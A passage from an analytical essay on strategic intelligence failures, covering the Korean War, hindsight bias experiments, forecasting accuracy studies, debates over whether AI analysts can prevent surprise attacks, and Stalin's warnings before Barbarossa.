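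The two American failures both happened in Korea in 1950. North Korea's invasion of the South in June surprised most officials in Washington, who had collected little intelligence on the area. By the autumn there was much better evidence that China was about to enter the war, but General Douglas MacArthur kept advancing north. When American troops captured Chinese soldiers, his intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, insisted that they were North Koreans. Once it was obvious that Chinese units had arrived, he said they were only volunteers.

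Bar-Joseph and McDermott trace the failures largely to leaders' narcissism and strong need for cognitive closure, meaning a wish to settle a question early and keep it settled. Jervis, Dahl and colleagues (2018), in *ISSF Roundtable 10-15*, praise the comparisons but find the explanation incomplete. Joshua Rovner points out that Stalin was as vain before Moscow as he had been in June, so the theory seems to predict a second failure. To explain his success, Bar-Joseph and McDermott add a fear of being wrong again. Dahl complains that the main evidence that Stalin learned from the first failure is that he listened the second time. Jeffrey Friedman notes that MacArthur bore little responsibility for the first Korean surprise, so it was not clear what he should have learned from it.

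The personality theory may not apply far beyond such extreme characters, as Genevieve Lester suggests in the same roundtable. But the Chinese intervention is a hard case for anyone who blames intelligence failures on ambiguous evidence. Prisoners are about as clear as evidence gets in war, and a different intelligence chief would probably have reported them accurately.

Willoughby may also have known better. Bar-Joseph and Jack Levy argue in *Conscious Action and the Study of Intelligence Failure* (2009) that scholars have concentrated on honest error and neglected officials who deliberately distort or withhold intelligence. They apply the argument to the Soviet failure of 1941, when officers who had lived through Stalin's purges had good reason to fear contradicting him, and to the Israeli failure of 1973, when the head of military intelligence misled his superiors about a secret listening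 system he had not switched on. Training people to notice their biases does not prevent deliberate distortion. To prevent it, a government would need to remove the people responsible and protect subordinates who disagree with them. But deliberate distortion is hard to prove, because an officer who holds back a report he thinks is false behaves much like one who holds it back because it is unwelcome.

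These writers agree that particular failures had correctable causes but disagree about which to correct. Zegart wants different organisations, while Bar-Joseph and McDermott titled a 2008 article "Change the Analysts and Not the System". Levite attributes the success at Midway to better information, whereas McDermott and Bar-Joseph's *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) credits Rochefort with convincing Nimitz that he could trust the analysis. Nimitz took command only after Pearl Harbor, so both the information and the commander had changed by Midway, and comparing the two battles cannot show which change mattered more.

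### Betts's reply

Betts distrusts lessons from particular cases. As The American Interest summarises him, post-mortems tend to assume that if one approach failed, the opposite would have succeeded and will succeed next time. Before the 11 September attacks, American agencies did not put scattered clues together. A year after the attacks, they drew a confident conclusion about Iraq's weapons from thin evidence. These failures were opposites, like those over the 1973 war and Cyprus.

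Relying on intercepted messages to prevent another Pearl Harbor carried its own risk. A fleet that risks its carriers on such messages is vulnerable to an enemy who stops using the radio or sends false ones, which is why Marshall was so uneasy. But this risk did not cancel the gain at Midway, and Betts accepts that reforms can make failure somewhat rarer.

Failures can also continue even if each has a correctable cause. Suppose Sudmark's intelligence service has 20 independent weaknesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a failure in any crisis. The chance of at least one failure per crisis is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. After each failure, an inquiry finds one weakness responsible and the service removes it. If the repairs last and do no harm, ten of them reduce the risk to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10 per cent. That is a large improvement, but a service that learns only from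 its failures would need about 70 crises, on average, to achieve it. If each repair creates a new weakness of the same size, the risk stays at 18 per cent, even though every inquiry identified the cause correctly.

Betts and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how long repairs last and what new errors they cause, and studying failures one at a time cannot settle that.

### What a better analyst could prevent

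If Levite and Dahl are right, a better analyst working from the same files would prevent few of the surprises caused by missing information. Better collection should make those surprises rarer. But reasoning can also produce information, as it did with the water message, when Holmes worked out what evidence would settle the question and how to get it. An analyst who is good at this, and who can get others to act on the idea, could prevent some failures that look like failures of collection.

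Failures of temperament should also become rarer if governments put less vain and more open-minded people in important posts. How much a better analyst would help depends on the post. In Willoughby's job, such an analyst could have told MacArthur who the prisoners were, though MacArthur might not have listened. Two ranks lower, the same analyst would have written an accurate report, but Willoughby would have suppressed it.

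## The view that famous failures are a misleading sample

Betts and his critics draw opposite lessons from much the same disasters. Other researchers doubt that the disasters can support either lesson, because people judge a failure knowing how it ended, and because successes leave much less evidence. Some of these researchers have measured how often analysts are right, and several of their results are better than the famous cases suggest.

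### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 and recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced the work. The 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), describes three experiments on Israeli students.

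In the first experiment, students read a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some details favoured the Gurkhas, who were brave and fought on their own ground, and others favoured the British, who faced only about 12,000 men. The Before group read nothing else. Four After groups each read one more sentence, which presented a different outcome as true: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or one of two kinds of stalemate. At least three of these groups were therefore told a false outcome. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

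The Before group gave the British a 33.8 per cent chance of winning, while students who believed the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. The figures for a Gurkha victory were 21.3 and 38.4 per cent. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, some about a near-riot in Atlanta or a patient in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, the outcome seemed more likely to students who thought it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, from about 25 per cent to about 36.

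A rise is not always a mistake because, as Fischhoff concedes, someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about Gurkhas. So in the second experiment he told students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates still rose by 9.2 points on average. In the third, students who knew an outcome guessed the answers of students who did not. Their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

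The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11. This illustrates Wohlstetter's point about signals and noise, since the reported outcome affected how much the sentence looked like a signal rather than noise.

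Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a moderately large effect. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, are a reason not to rely on Fischhoff's exact numbers. A related concern with testing AI forecasters on past events is that a model may have learned the outcomes in training.

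### What hindsight does to an inquiry

Richards Heuer of the CIA applied these findings to intelligence in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999). Members of an inquiry into a failure have to decide whether analysts should have foreseen the event from the information they had. Like the students in Fischhoff's third experiment, they know the outcome and must imagine the judgment of people who didn't. Heuer concluded that investigators will tend to criticise analysts more harshly than the analysts deserve. He added that people who do not regularly read intelligence reports form their opinion of analysts largely from these inquiries.

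Because of the same bias, analysts who rely on memory will probably think their own record is better than it is. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, researchers asked 119 people to estimate the chances of various events during the trips. Three to six months later, they asked them to recall their original estimates. For events they thought had happened, 84 per cent remembered giving higher probabilities than they had.

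Hindsight bias also affects the officials who read the reports. In another experiment Heuer describes, people who saw factual questions with the correct answers marked overestimated what they would have known unaided. An official who reads an accurate estimate may likewise feel that he knew it all along, and so give the analysts less credit and perhaps less attention next time.

Heuer suggests that investigators ask whether the opposite outcome would have looked predictable from the same information. Suppose Norland's tanks had gone home after three weeks. If an inquiry could have explained just as convincingly why they were obviously there for an exercise, Sudmark's file did not settle whether they were. This is a good test, though Heuer says only that it may help. Simply warning people about the bias did not help in the experiments.

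It is unclear how much hindsight bias excuses real analysts. Heuer writes that knowing an outcome roughly doubles its perceived probability, but in Fischhoff's data the odds doubled, and the probability rose by less. The participants were students who had read a paragraph, and when Heuer tried to repeat one of the experiments with analysts, he got no clear result. The CIA also has an obvious interest in the argument, and *Why Bad Things Happen*, another of its publications, repeats it. A bias of ten percentage points could make a reasonable judgment look careless, but it is too small to explain why Willoughby's judgment about his Chinese prisoners looks careless.

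### The quiet months

Even an investigator free of hindsight bias would be misled by looking only at the months before attacks. Suppose Norland makes five attacks on Sudmark's border, most of them small, over 20 years. The signals are troop movements near the border together with cancelled leave. These invented numbers cover all 240 months:

| | Attack followed | No attack followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
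| Signals present | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Signals absent | 1 | 199 | 200 |
| Total | 5 | 235 | 240 |

An inquiry into the attacks uses the first column. It finds that the signals came before four of the five attacks and asks why analysts ignored them. But the analysts had seen the same signals in 36 other months when nothing happened, so an attack followed in only 10 per cent of the months with signals. The signals were still useful, because an attack followed in 0.5 per cent of the months without them.

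If the signals had appeared in only 4 quiet months instead of 36, an attack would have followed them half the time, and ignoring them would have been much harder to defend. The first column would be the same. So however carefully an inquiry reads the file, it cannot tell a reasonable miss from a negligent one without counting the quiet months.

Zegart's 23 missed opportunities to disrupt the plot of 11 September all come from a known failure. To judge how bad the misses were, we would need to know how many similar leads the CIA and FBI handled in the 1990s, and how many of those led nowhere. Dahl, and Bar-Joseph and McDermott, did better than most by comparing failures with successes. But they too picked cases that people already knew about, so their samples leave out periods with no known attack or plot.

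Selection can also make intelligence look better than it is. Few people investigate a wrong estimate that did no harm, or a false alarm that only disrupted some soldiers' leave. Midway is famous because the Americans won, and an equally good forecast before a defeat might be much less well known. The famous cases are therefore unrepresentative, but this does not by itself show that the ordinary record is good.

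### Successes that look like false alarms

Some successes are missing from the record because intelligence services keep them secret. If Sudmark has an agent in Norland's defence ministry, announcing that he foiled an attack would probably get him shot. But this secrecy is far from complete, because officials leak successes when it suits them, as the accounts of American warnings about the Strait of Hormuz suggest.

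Other successes are recorded as false alarms because the attacker, as Betts describes, cancelled after losing surprise. Historians have to consider whether this happened with Israel's alarm of May 1973.

This changes the table too. If Norland planned to attack in 6 of the 36 quiet months with signals, and cancelled when Sudmark responded, the signals pointed to a planned attack in 10 months out of 40. That would make them two and a half times as reliable as Sudmark's records suggest. Only Norland's archives could show whether it had planned those attacks.

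The argument is also convenient for anyone who has raised a false alarm, because he can always say that his warning deterred the enemy. Without evidence from the enemy's side, that claim deserves little weight in any particular case.

Terrorism leaves a better record, because the authorities usually arrest plotters and take them to court. In a 2011 article, Dahl reviewed 176 plots against American targets over about 25 years that the authorities stopped or that failed for other reasons. That is more than someone who had read only about the embassy bombings and 11 September would expect.

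But a count of failed plots does not measure how often intelligence succeeds. Some plots fail because the bomb does not go off. Others involve amateurs who might never have managed an attack, especially if an undercover officer was helping them. The count also leaves out plots that stayed secret or that the plotters quietly dropped. And stopping a plot by arresting a few people is different from judging whether a foreign president will go to war, which the president may not have decided yet.

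### How accurate analysts are when someone keeps score

A more direct approach is to collect analysts' forecasts, good and bad, and check them against events. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, did this for the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for senior officials. The division's 15 analysts had put numerical probabilities on their forecasts in internal drafts. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made from March 2005 to December 2011, using outcomes judged by two experts from outside the division.

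The forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. That measure counts a forecast of 60 per cent the same as one of 99 per cent, so Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Canadian forecasts scored 0.074. They explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts.

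Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, was good but imperfect. The forecasts were off by 12.7 percentage points on average, mostly because the analysts were underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes reduced the gap to 4.6 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for instance changing 75 per cent to 90. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts who must defend their work to sceptical managers learn to be cautious.

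The sample excludes about a sixth of the division's unconditional forecasts, which were worded too vaguely to be assigned a number, and about a fifth of the rest, which had no clear outcome. Scoring those with unclear outcomes as partly right raised the Brier score only to 0.090, so the exclusions probably do not explain the result. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 Canadian forecasts that used words such as "likely" instead of numbers. These forecasts were also well calibrated and underconfident.

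American analysts look less impressive in a smaller comparison. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared 99 forecasts from 41 reports that several agencies had agreed on with forecasts from a prediction market inside the American intelligence agencies. Several hundred regular participants traded shares in possible events, and the market used the share price as its forecast. The reports gave no numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and inferred the probability each report implied. The market's probabilities were closer to the truth than the reports' by 0.114 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

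*Too soon to tell* (2019), a commentary on the study, disputes that this shows the market to be more accurate. It notes that the readers stated their own opinions before inferring what the reports meant. Stastny and Lehner had checked whether these opinions biased their readings. They found that 61 per cent of the inferred probabilities leaned the same way as the reader's own view, compared with the 50 per cent expected from unbiased reading, and called the effect small. But 16 of the questions had only one reader and another 40 had two, so one person's misreading could have a large effect. The market's forecasts could also reflect the latest news on the day of the comparison, while some reports were months old.

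If the market really was better than the reports, the reports had room for improvement, which is encouraging for reform. The market's participants worked for the same agencies, so combining their judgments would have produced better estimates without any new spies or satellites.

### Overconfident officials

The largest study of this kind gives a much worse impression. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials attending staff colleges and similar institutions. They came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, and each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

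When these officials said that a statement had a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 58 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than they would have by answering 50 per cent to everything. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit to their scores. They were also more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones, which Friedman connects with the habit of exaggerating threats.

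Part of this is easy to improve. Friedman gave some participants, chosen at random, a short explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. They spent about two minutes on it and scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not seen it. Lower scores are better, so this was a real gain for two minutes' work, but they would have done better still by always answering 50 per cent.

These results conflict with the Canadian ones less than they seem to. Friedman's officials answered a survey quickly, often outside their specialism, and 73 per cent were serving military officers. The Canadian forecasts came from regional specialists whose managers and colleagues had reviewed their drafts. Specialist knowledge and review seem likely to explain much of the difference, although no one has run both tests on the same people.

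If so, the findings fit Betts's view that leaders are more often to blame than analysts. Ministers and generals make many decisions on first impressions, without the review that a written estimate goes through. So a well-calibrated analyst who gives a probability of 70 per cent may be advising someone whose own certainty is a poor guide to whether they are right. Friedman's participants were not heads of government, however, so this is only a reasonable guess.

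### Why a good average may not be enough

Defenders of the inevitability view have a strong reply to the Canadian figures. Most of the forecasts were about fairly routine matters, and good average accuracy is weak evidence that analysts can predict rare attacks that an enemy is hiding. The data partly support this reply. The variance that Mandel and Barnes report implies that the events in their forecasts happened either about 40 or about 60 per cent of the time, and surprise attacks are far rarer than that.

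One of their sample forecasts gave a 10 per cent chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. If war came after such a forecast, the forecast's Brier score would be 0.81 instead of 0.01. Averaged over 1,514 forecasts, this would raise the division's score only from 0.074 to about 0.0745, even though a government could lose a war because of that forecast.

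A score also cannot include a forecast that nobody made. This is why the British committee that missed the Berlin blockade and the invasion of South Korea did well in its own review. If Sudmark's analysts never ask whether Norland might attack through the mountain pass, their statistics will not include a forecast about it.

Mandel and Barnes tested whether easy questions explained their results. They measured how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was only slightly lower for harder questions (0.913) than for easier ones (0.966). The follow-up found that the most authoritative judgments in each report were as good as the rest. This is decent evidence that the analysts were not merely predicting the obvious. But success on hard questions, such as who will win a power struggle, may not carry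 over to questions on which an opponent is planting false evidence.

Nuclear weapons programmes are closer to the cases in dispute, because governments hide them. Friedman reports that Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American national estimates and found that the early ones were quite overconfident but that quality improved over time. This is evidence that the rate of error can be lowered, at least on one concealed subject. Miller's study does not cover surprise attacks, where there are far fewer events to count.

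Critics of the sample are right that famous failures cannot show how often capable analysts fail. At least one division has rarely failed on ordinary political questions, but the failure rate on rare attacks by a deceptive enemy could be 20 per cent or 80 per cent, and we could not tell which from the disasters or the scorecards.

### The records that would settle it

Better evidence would start with analysts answering the same question at fixed intervals, whether or not anything seemed to be happening. On the first of every month, Sudmark's staff might write down the probability that Norland will attack within 30 days. This would fill in all four cells of the table, and nobody would have to rely on memory to know what the analysts had thought.

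An inquiry could test reviewers blind by giving them files from the months before attacks and from quiet months, with the outcomes removed, and asking which were which. If the reviewers could pick out the file from before an attack, the failure was probably avoidable, and the inquiry could look at what they had noticed. Otherwise, the analysts at the time deserve little blame. Famous attacks would be useless for this test because any competent reviewer would recognise them.

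One country would not face enough attacks to show how often its intelligence service misses them. Over four attacks, a service that misses half of all attacks has a 31 per cent chance of missing at most one, and a service that misses a quarter has a 26 per cent chance of missing two or more. Governments would have to pool decades of records, and historians would need the attackers' archives to find the plans that a warning had stopped.

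The Canadian division has shown that the scorekeeping, at least, is practical. According to Friedman, the American agencies have traditionally resisted it on the grounds that it could expose their analysts to excessive criticism.

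## What is claimed for and against AI analysts

Joel Brenner thinks AI analysts will face most of the same causes of failure as human ones. He was inspector general of the NSA and later led American counterintelligence policy under the first three directors of national intelligence. Any stake he has in the question is in the standing of his former profession. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), an article in International Security, he argues that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasting but will not eliminate strategic surprise. His essay *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) makes the case for general readers.

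### Missing evidence and the 38 days over Cuba

Brenner first argues that an AI system can have far more data than anyone could read and still lack the item it needs. North Korea, for example, remains hard to spy on, and legal and classification rules restrict what agencies can use. Opponents also plant false information, which AI makes easier to produce in bulk. Sticher, in *War and peace in the age of AI*, expects decision-makers to benefit from AI despite the disinformation. But her paper is a reflective essay, and neither she nor Brenner measures the benefits of AI against the harm from disinformation.

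Brenner also distrusts training AI on the past. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that war provides little training data because it is rare and confused. Developers can add synthetic data, artificial examples with the statistical properties of real ones, but Brenner objects that these imitate history too.

His example is the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962, he writes, the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviets had not put offensive missiles there, because they had never done anything like it. He thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake.

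The CIA published its estimate on 19 September, according to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, only four days after the first medium-range missiles had reached a Cuban port. So more flights could hardly have given the estimate's drafters much evidence. They erred mainly in inferring what Khrushchev would dare to do.

The missing photographs mattered more over the next few weeks. *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* (2013) recounts that John McCone, the director of central intelligence, demanded a return to sweeping overflights but got only a curtailed flight over western Cuba. A U-2 crossed the island on 14 October and photographed the missile sites. The Soviets had not tried to hide the sites from the air, as Heitchue (2022) notes, so earlier flights would probably have found them.

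A system trained on history also might not have repeated the mistake. Even if the Soviets had never placed such missiles abroad, the United States had Jupiter missiles in Turkey. An analyst who considered what great powers do, not just what the Soviets had done, would have found a precedent. Whether an AI analyst would have looked beyond the Soviets depends on how it reasons as well as how old its data is.

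### Closed minds, rival systems and an open future

Brenner's next reason is that AI cannot open closed minds. He cites President Trump's confidence about the Strait of Hormuz and the Israeli military intelligence chief's certainty in 1973 that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, agree that leaders can be surprised even after a warning, for instance because it came too early or did not fit their agenda.

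Trump was a reader of intelligence, so even a better analyst might not have persuaded him. The Israeli officer ran the analysis himself, and an AI system doing his job would not necessarily have been as certain. Brenner adds that American officers in 1941 refused to run a wargame of an attack on Pearl Harbor because the attack seemed too improbable. AI could make such a game easy to run, but the officers could still have ignored the result.

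AI systems will also compete with one another. NDU Press (2026), the publisher at the US military's National Defense University, describes an accelerating contest to degrade and defeat an adversary's analytic systems. Brenner expects rival systems within a single government to disagree. He would worry more if they agreed, because a consensus makes surprise more likely. Betts objected to merging agencies for a similar reason. Brenner also says AI can learn to consider Handel's paradox but cannot remove it.

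Brenner thinks even good data would not make the future predictable, because the same situation can lead to several outcomes. He quotes the meteorologist who described the butterfly effect: "precise, very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent". Politics is even harder to forecast than the weather, because people react to forecasts. If Sudmark calls up its reserves because it expects an attack, Norland may cancel the attack or strike somewhere else. Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) similarly argues that if AI becomes good at predicting the solution to a problem, a savvy adversary will try to change the problem.

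The point about contingency applies more strongly over years than over the last few days before an attack, when the fleet may already be at sea. The point about reactions is more awkward, for two reasons. A successful warning can look like a false alarm, and if Norland learns which signs Sudmark's AI analyst relies on, it can hide or fake them. A more accurate system gives Norland a stronger reason to try.

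### The case for AI warning

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Brenner by October 2026, so the other side's answers have to come from work that does not address him. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) give the most detailed answer in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, which they wrote for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American organisation that urges intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and for a security centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

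They argue that human analysts are short of time, overlook relevant data and can hold on to old assumptions. AI systems could monitor many more indicators in many more countries, including places that intelligence services usually neglect. They think AI is most promising for tracking the conditions that make conflict likely and for quickly working out what might follow a shock. They do not expect AI to predict the day a war will start, but they think even slightly earlier warning would be valuable.

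They also admit that, as of April 2025, no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. They blame scarce and inconsistent data, and the difficulty of modelling individual leaders, who may be impulsive or deceptive. Some of the experts they interviewed doubted that AI would ever identify the moment a conflict breaks out. Brenner makes much the same complaints about data and modelling leaders.

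As evidence of promise, they cite Rhombus Power, a company that reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Raven Sentry, an American military system that predicted Taliban attacks. But they do not say how many false alarms either produced. Without those figures, the evidence has the same weakness as an inquiry that looks only at the months before attacks.

Their plan is to collect data on tens of thousands of conflicts and crises, where most existing collections hold dozens or hundreds, then build a varied set of models and eventually combine the data and models in one simulation platform. The platform would use synthetic data to go beyond the historical record, which Brenner doubts synthetic data can do. This could work if the simulation captured how wars begin, but the "standard model of conflict" that the plan relies on does not yet exist. A single platform could also spread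 one mistake through every estimate, whereas the varied models might expose it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest, by comparison with new military space organisations, that the middle phase alone might need 1,200 to 1,300 people and $220 million to $560 million to set up. They want governments to treat it as part of a larger push towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). An organisation that already campaigns for AI in intelligence has a reason to find it promising, so its admission about existing systems is more persuasive than its hopes for future ones.

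In April 2023, former officials described in The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can - and Can't - Do for US Intelligence* how AI tools might have changed the analysis of Iraq before the 2003 war. They wrote that the tools could have kept older reports in view when analysts changed jobs, and tracked the movements of a vehicle that American officials wrongly identified as a mobile biological laboratory. The tools could also have exposed "layering", in which analysts build one judgment on another and lose the caveats.

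These are plausible fixes for errors of inference and organisation, but the officials describe what tools could have done and did not test any. They also have some interest in blaming part of the failure on missing technology. They concede that AI could not have ensured that analysts asked the right question. They say that analysts preparing the 2002 estimate asked what evidence there was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, when the right question was how confident anyone could be. Their claim that AI cannot plan or evaluate now looks wrong.

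In OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues draw the lesson from the past two decades that deep learning will solve any problem on which success can be measured, given enough data and computing power. They say AI has recently matched experts at forecasting world events, but they list its performance under deception and its ability to forecast behaviour as open questions.

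War is a hard case for that lesson, because data are scarce and success is difficult to measure. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that easier prediction makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, and that war may lack both. OpenAI sells AI systems, so it gains if governments think they are strategically important. Its paper, by Pruet and colleagues, is also not fully independent of SCSP's work, since they interviewed one SCSP adviser and thank another member of its staff for comments.

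### The middle position

The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, has published a wider range of views than either camp holds. Galascione (2023), in *An Inevitable Future?*, told readers to prepare for the end of human intelligence analysis. Sceptics writing in the journal accept that AI can summarise reports and take over routine work, but doubt that it can judge the intentions of a few foreign leaders from partial and sometimes false evidence. *Limits of Prediction* argues more mildly that prediction is difficult but can be improved by better training, hiring and technology. *The Analytic Edge*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, likewise expects AI to automate parts of the work and leave people more time for strategic analysis.

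This division of labour relies on people to check the machine. The Harvard researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with a high-quality AI tool became careless and deferred to it. If intelligence analysts did the same, a service might keep its human analysts and still lose most of their independent judgment.

### Must a general AI share human quirks?

Brenner's argument is weakest on AGI. He defines it as AI capable of human thought and emotion but more powerful than any human brain. He then infers that it will have quirks and biases because it is humanlike, but his definition already contains that conclusion. Balakrishnan and colleagues define AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and such a system could reason quite differently from humans.

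An essay in War on the Rocks cites AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that human precedent did not constrain. This shows that a very capable system need not copy people, at least in games. But a game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and nobody can replay the autumn of 1962 a million times to learn what Khrushchev would do. A system that learns from human writing may well pick up human biases, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment rather than settled by definition.

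Brenner has a better argument that does not depend on calling AI "humanlike". He says every way of organising information has its own tendencies, so a machine with a point of view can be surprised. This is true, but we cannot infer from it how often that would happen. If the machine's tendencies differed from ours, it might catch some human mistakes while making new ones. The advocates' case is no better. Balakrishnan and colleagues say generative AI is less susceptible to human cognitive biases, but the only study they cite in that sentence is about detecting hallucinations, the false statements that such systems invent.

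He also predicts that AGI will be "wonderfully persuasive", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI cannot open closed minds. Betts wanted persuasive analysts when he urged intelligence officers to grab their leaders by the lapels. But a persuasive AI could also talk a leader into a mistake.

### Evidence that may not exist

Brenner's argument is much stronger when he says that the necessary evidence may be unavailable. Either nobody has collected it, as with the missiles in Cuba in late September 1962, or the opponent has not yet decided what to do.

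Pruet and colleagues suggest a possible way to address the Cuban kind of gap. In an extreme case, they say, AI might use patterns in how people behave to work out roughly what ministers said in private, without a spy or a leak. Suppose Sudmark's AI analyst infers from fuel purchases, cancelled trips and the president's habits that Norland's cabinet has discussed an invasion. That inference could be very useful, especially if it helped collectors decide where to look. But Norland might have staged the purchases, so Sudmark would still need an independent way to check.

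Such an inference would help much less if the president were undecided. Even a perfect transcript of the cabinet meeting would leave both war and peace possible. An AI analyst could give a well-calibrated probability, which is worth having, but Sudmark could still be surprised.

### Where the two sides differ

Neither Brenner nor the advocates claim that AI will put an end to surprise, and both expect it to help analysts handle more material. Their real disagreements are narrower:

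1. Whether inference can replace collection. Pruet and colleagues think AI might uncover some secrets without spying, while Brenner expects crucial data to stay out of reach.
2. Whether learning from the past helps with events that have no close precedent. Balakrishnan and colleagues put their hopes in more data and simulation, which Brenner thinks will reproduce history.
3. Whether AI analysts will make fewer errors of inference than people, or at least different ones. Both sides assert an answer without much evidence.
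4. Whether opponents will cancel the gains by deceiving AI systems, or by changing their plans once they know what those systems can predict.
5. Whether better warnings will change what leaders do. Brenner doubts it. Balakrishnan and colleagues hope so, but admit that leaders who receive a warning earlier may decide that it can wait.

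## Whether the warning was in the evidence in 1941: Barbarossa and Pearl Harbor

Better reasoning can prevent a surprise only as far as the available evidence allows, and the evidence available before the two great surprise attacks of 1941 was very different. On 22 June, Germany invaded the Soviet Union in an operation code-named Barbarossa, after Stalin had received dozens of warnings. On 7 December, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for over a year, but those messages did not show where the Japanese fleet was going.

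### The warnings Stalin received

Steury (2006), reviewing *What Stalin Knew* by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings of the German invasion in 1940 and 1941. They came from all over Europe and from Japan, where the German ambassador was a source for the Soviet spy Richard Sorge. The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky writes in *Roundtable XX-30* (Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2019) that Stalin had precise and reliable reports of German intentions from December 1940, about two weeks after Hitler signed the invasion order.

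The Germans also could not hide their army. By June they and their allies had about 200 divisions, with some 3.5 million men, facing the Soviet Union, according to an account of Stalin's last day of peace on the website Weapons and Warfare.

Some of the warnings were weaker than the count suggests. Steury points out that German troop movements in July 1940 were not necessarily related to an invasion. Churchill and Roosevelt tried to warn Stalin, but he had no particular reason to trust them, and Britain stood to gain if he went to war with Germany.

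The warnings had also been repeatedly wrong about the date. Informants had named at least fourteen specific dates or periods that had passed by 21 June, and only two predictions were still open, one for 21 or 22 June and one for 22 to 25 June. Stalin understandably came to doubt his informants. But Hitler's order had called for the army to be ready by 15 May, and he later postponed the attack, so a spy who reported a May date may have been right when he wrote. The missed dates were a reason to distrust the next date, but a poor reason to stop worrying about an army that was still at the border and still growing.

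### The ultimatum that never came

The main alternative to the invasion theory was that Hitler was bluffing. On this view, he had massed his army to extort concessions and would issue an ultimatum before he attacked, which would give Stalin time to negotiate. German officials encouraged the idea. Hermann Göring, the German air force commander, told British contacts that he had drawn up a list of demands. The propaganda minister's staff spread a rumour that Hitler would ask for a 99-year lease on Ukraine.

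Hitler also seems to have lied to Stalin directly. Murphy's book reprints two letters in which Hitler claimed that he had moved troops east to protect them from British bombing and to conceal his preparations for invading Britain. He promised "on my honor as a head of state" not to attack. Steury allows that some may doubt the letters are authentic, but finds them hard to dismiss.

In the summer of 1941, Stalin believed, correctly, that Britain wanted to draw him into a war with Germany, that Germany needed Soviet supplies, and that Germany had lost the First World War by fighting on two fronts. He wrongly inferred from this that Hitler would not attack him before defeating Britain.

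Gorodetsky says that Stalin saw Hitler as a mirror image of himself, a clear case of mirror imaging. Stalin even let German aircraft inspect Soviet airfields and fuel depots, because he thought seeing so much strength would deter Hitler, as it would have deterred Stalin himself. But in 1942 Hitler told the Finnish commander, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, that he had had no idea the Soviet Union could start the war with 35,000 tanks, and that he would have invaded even if he had known.

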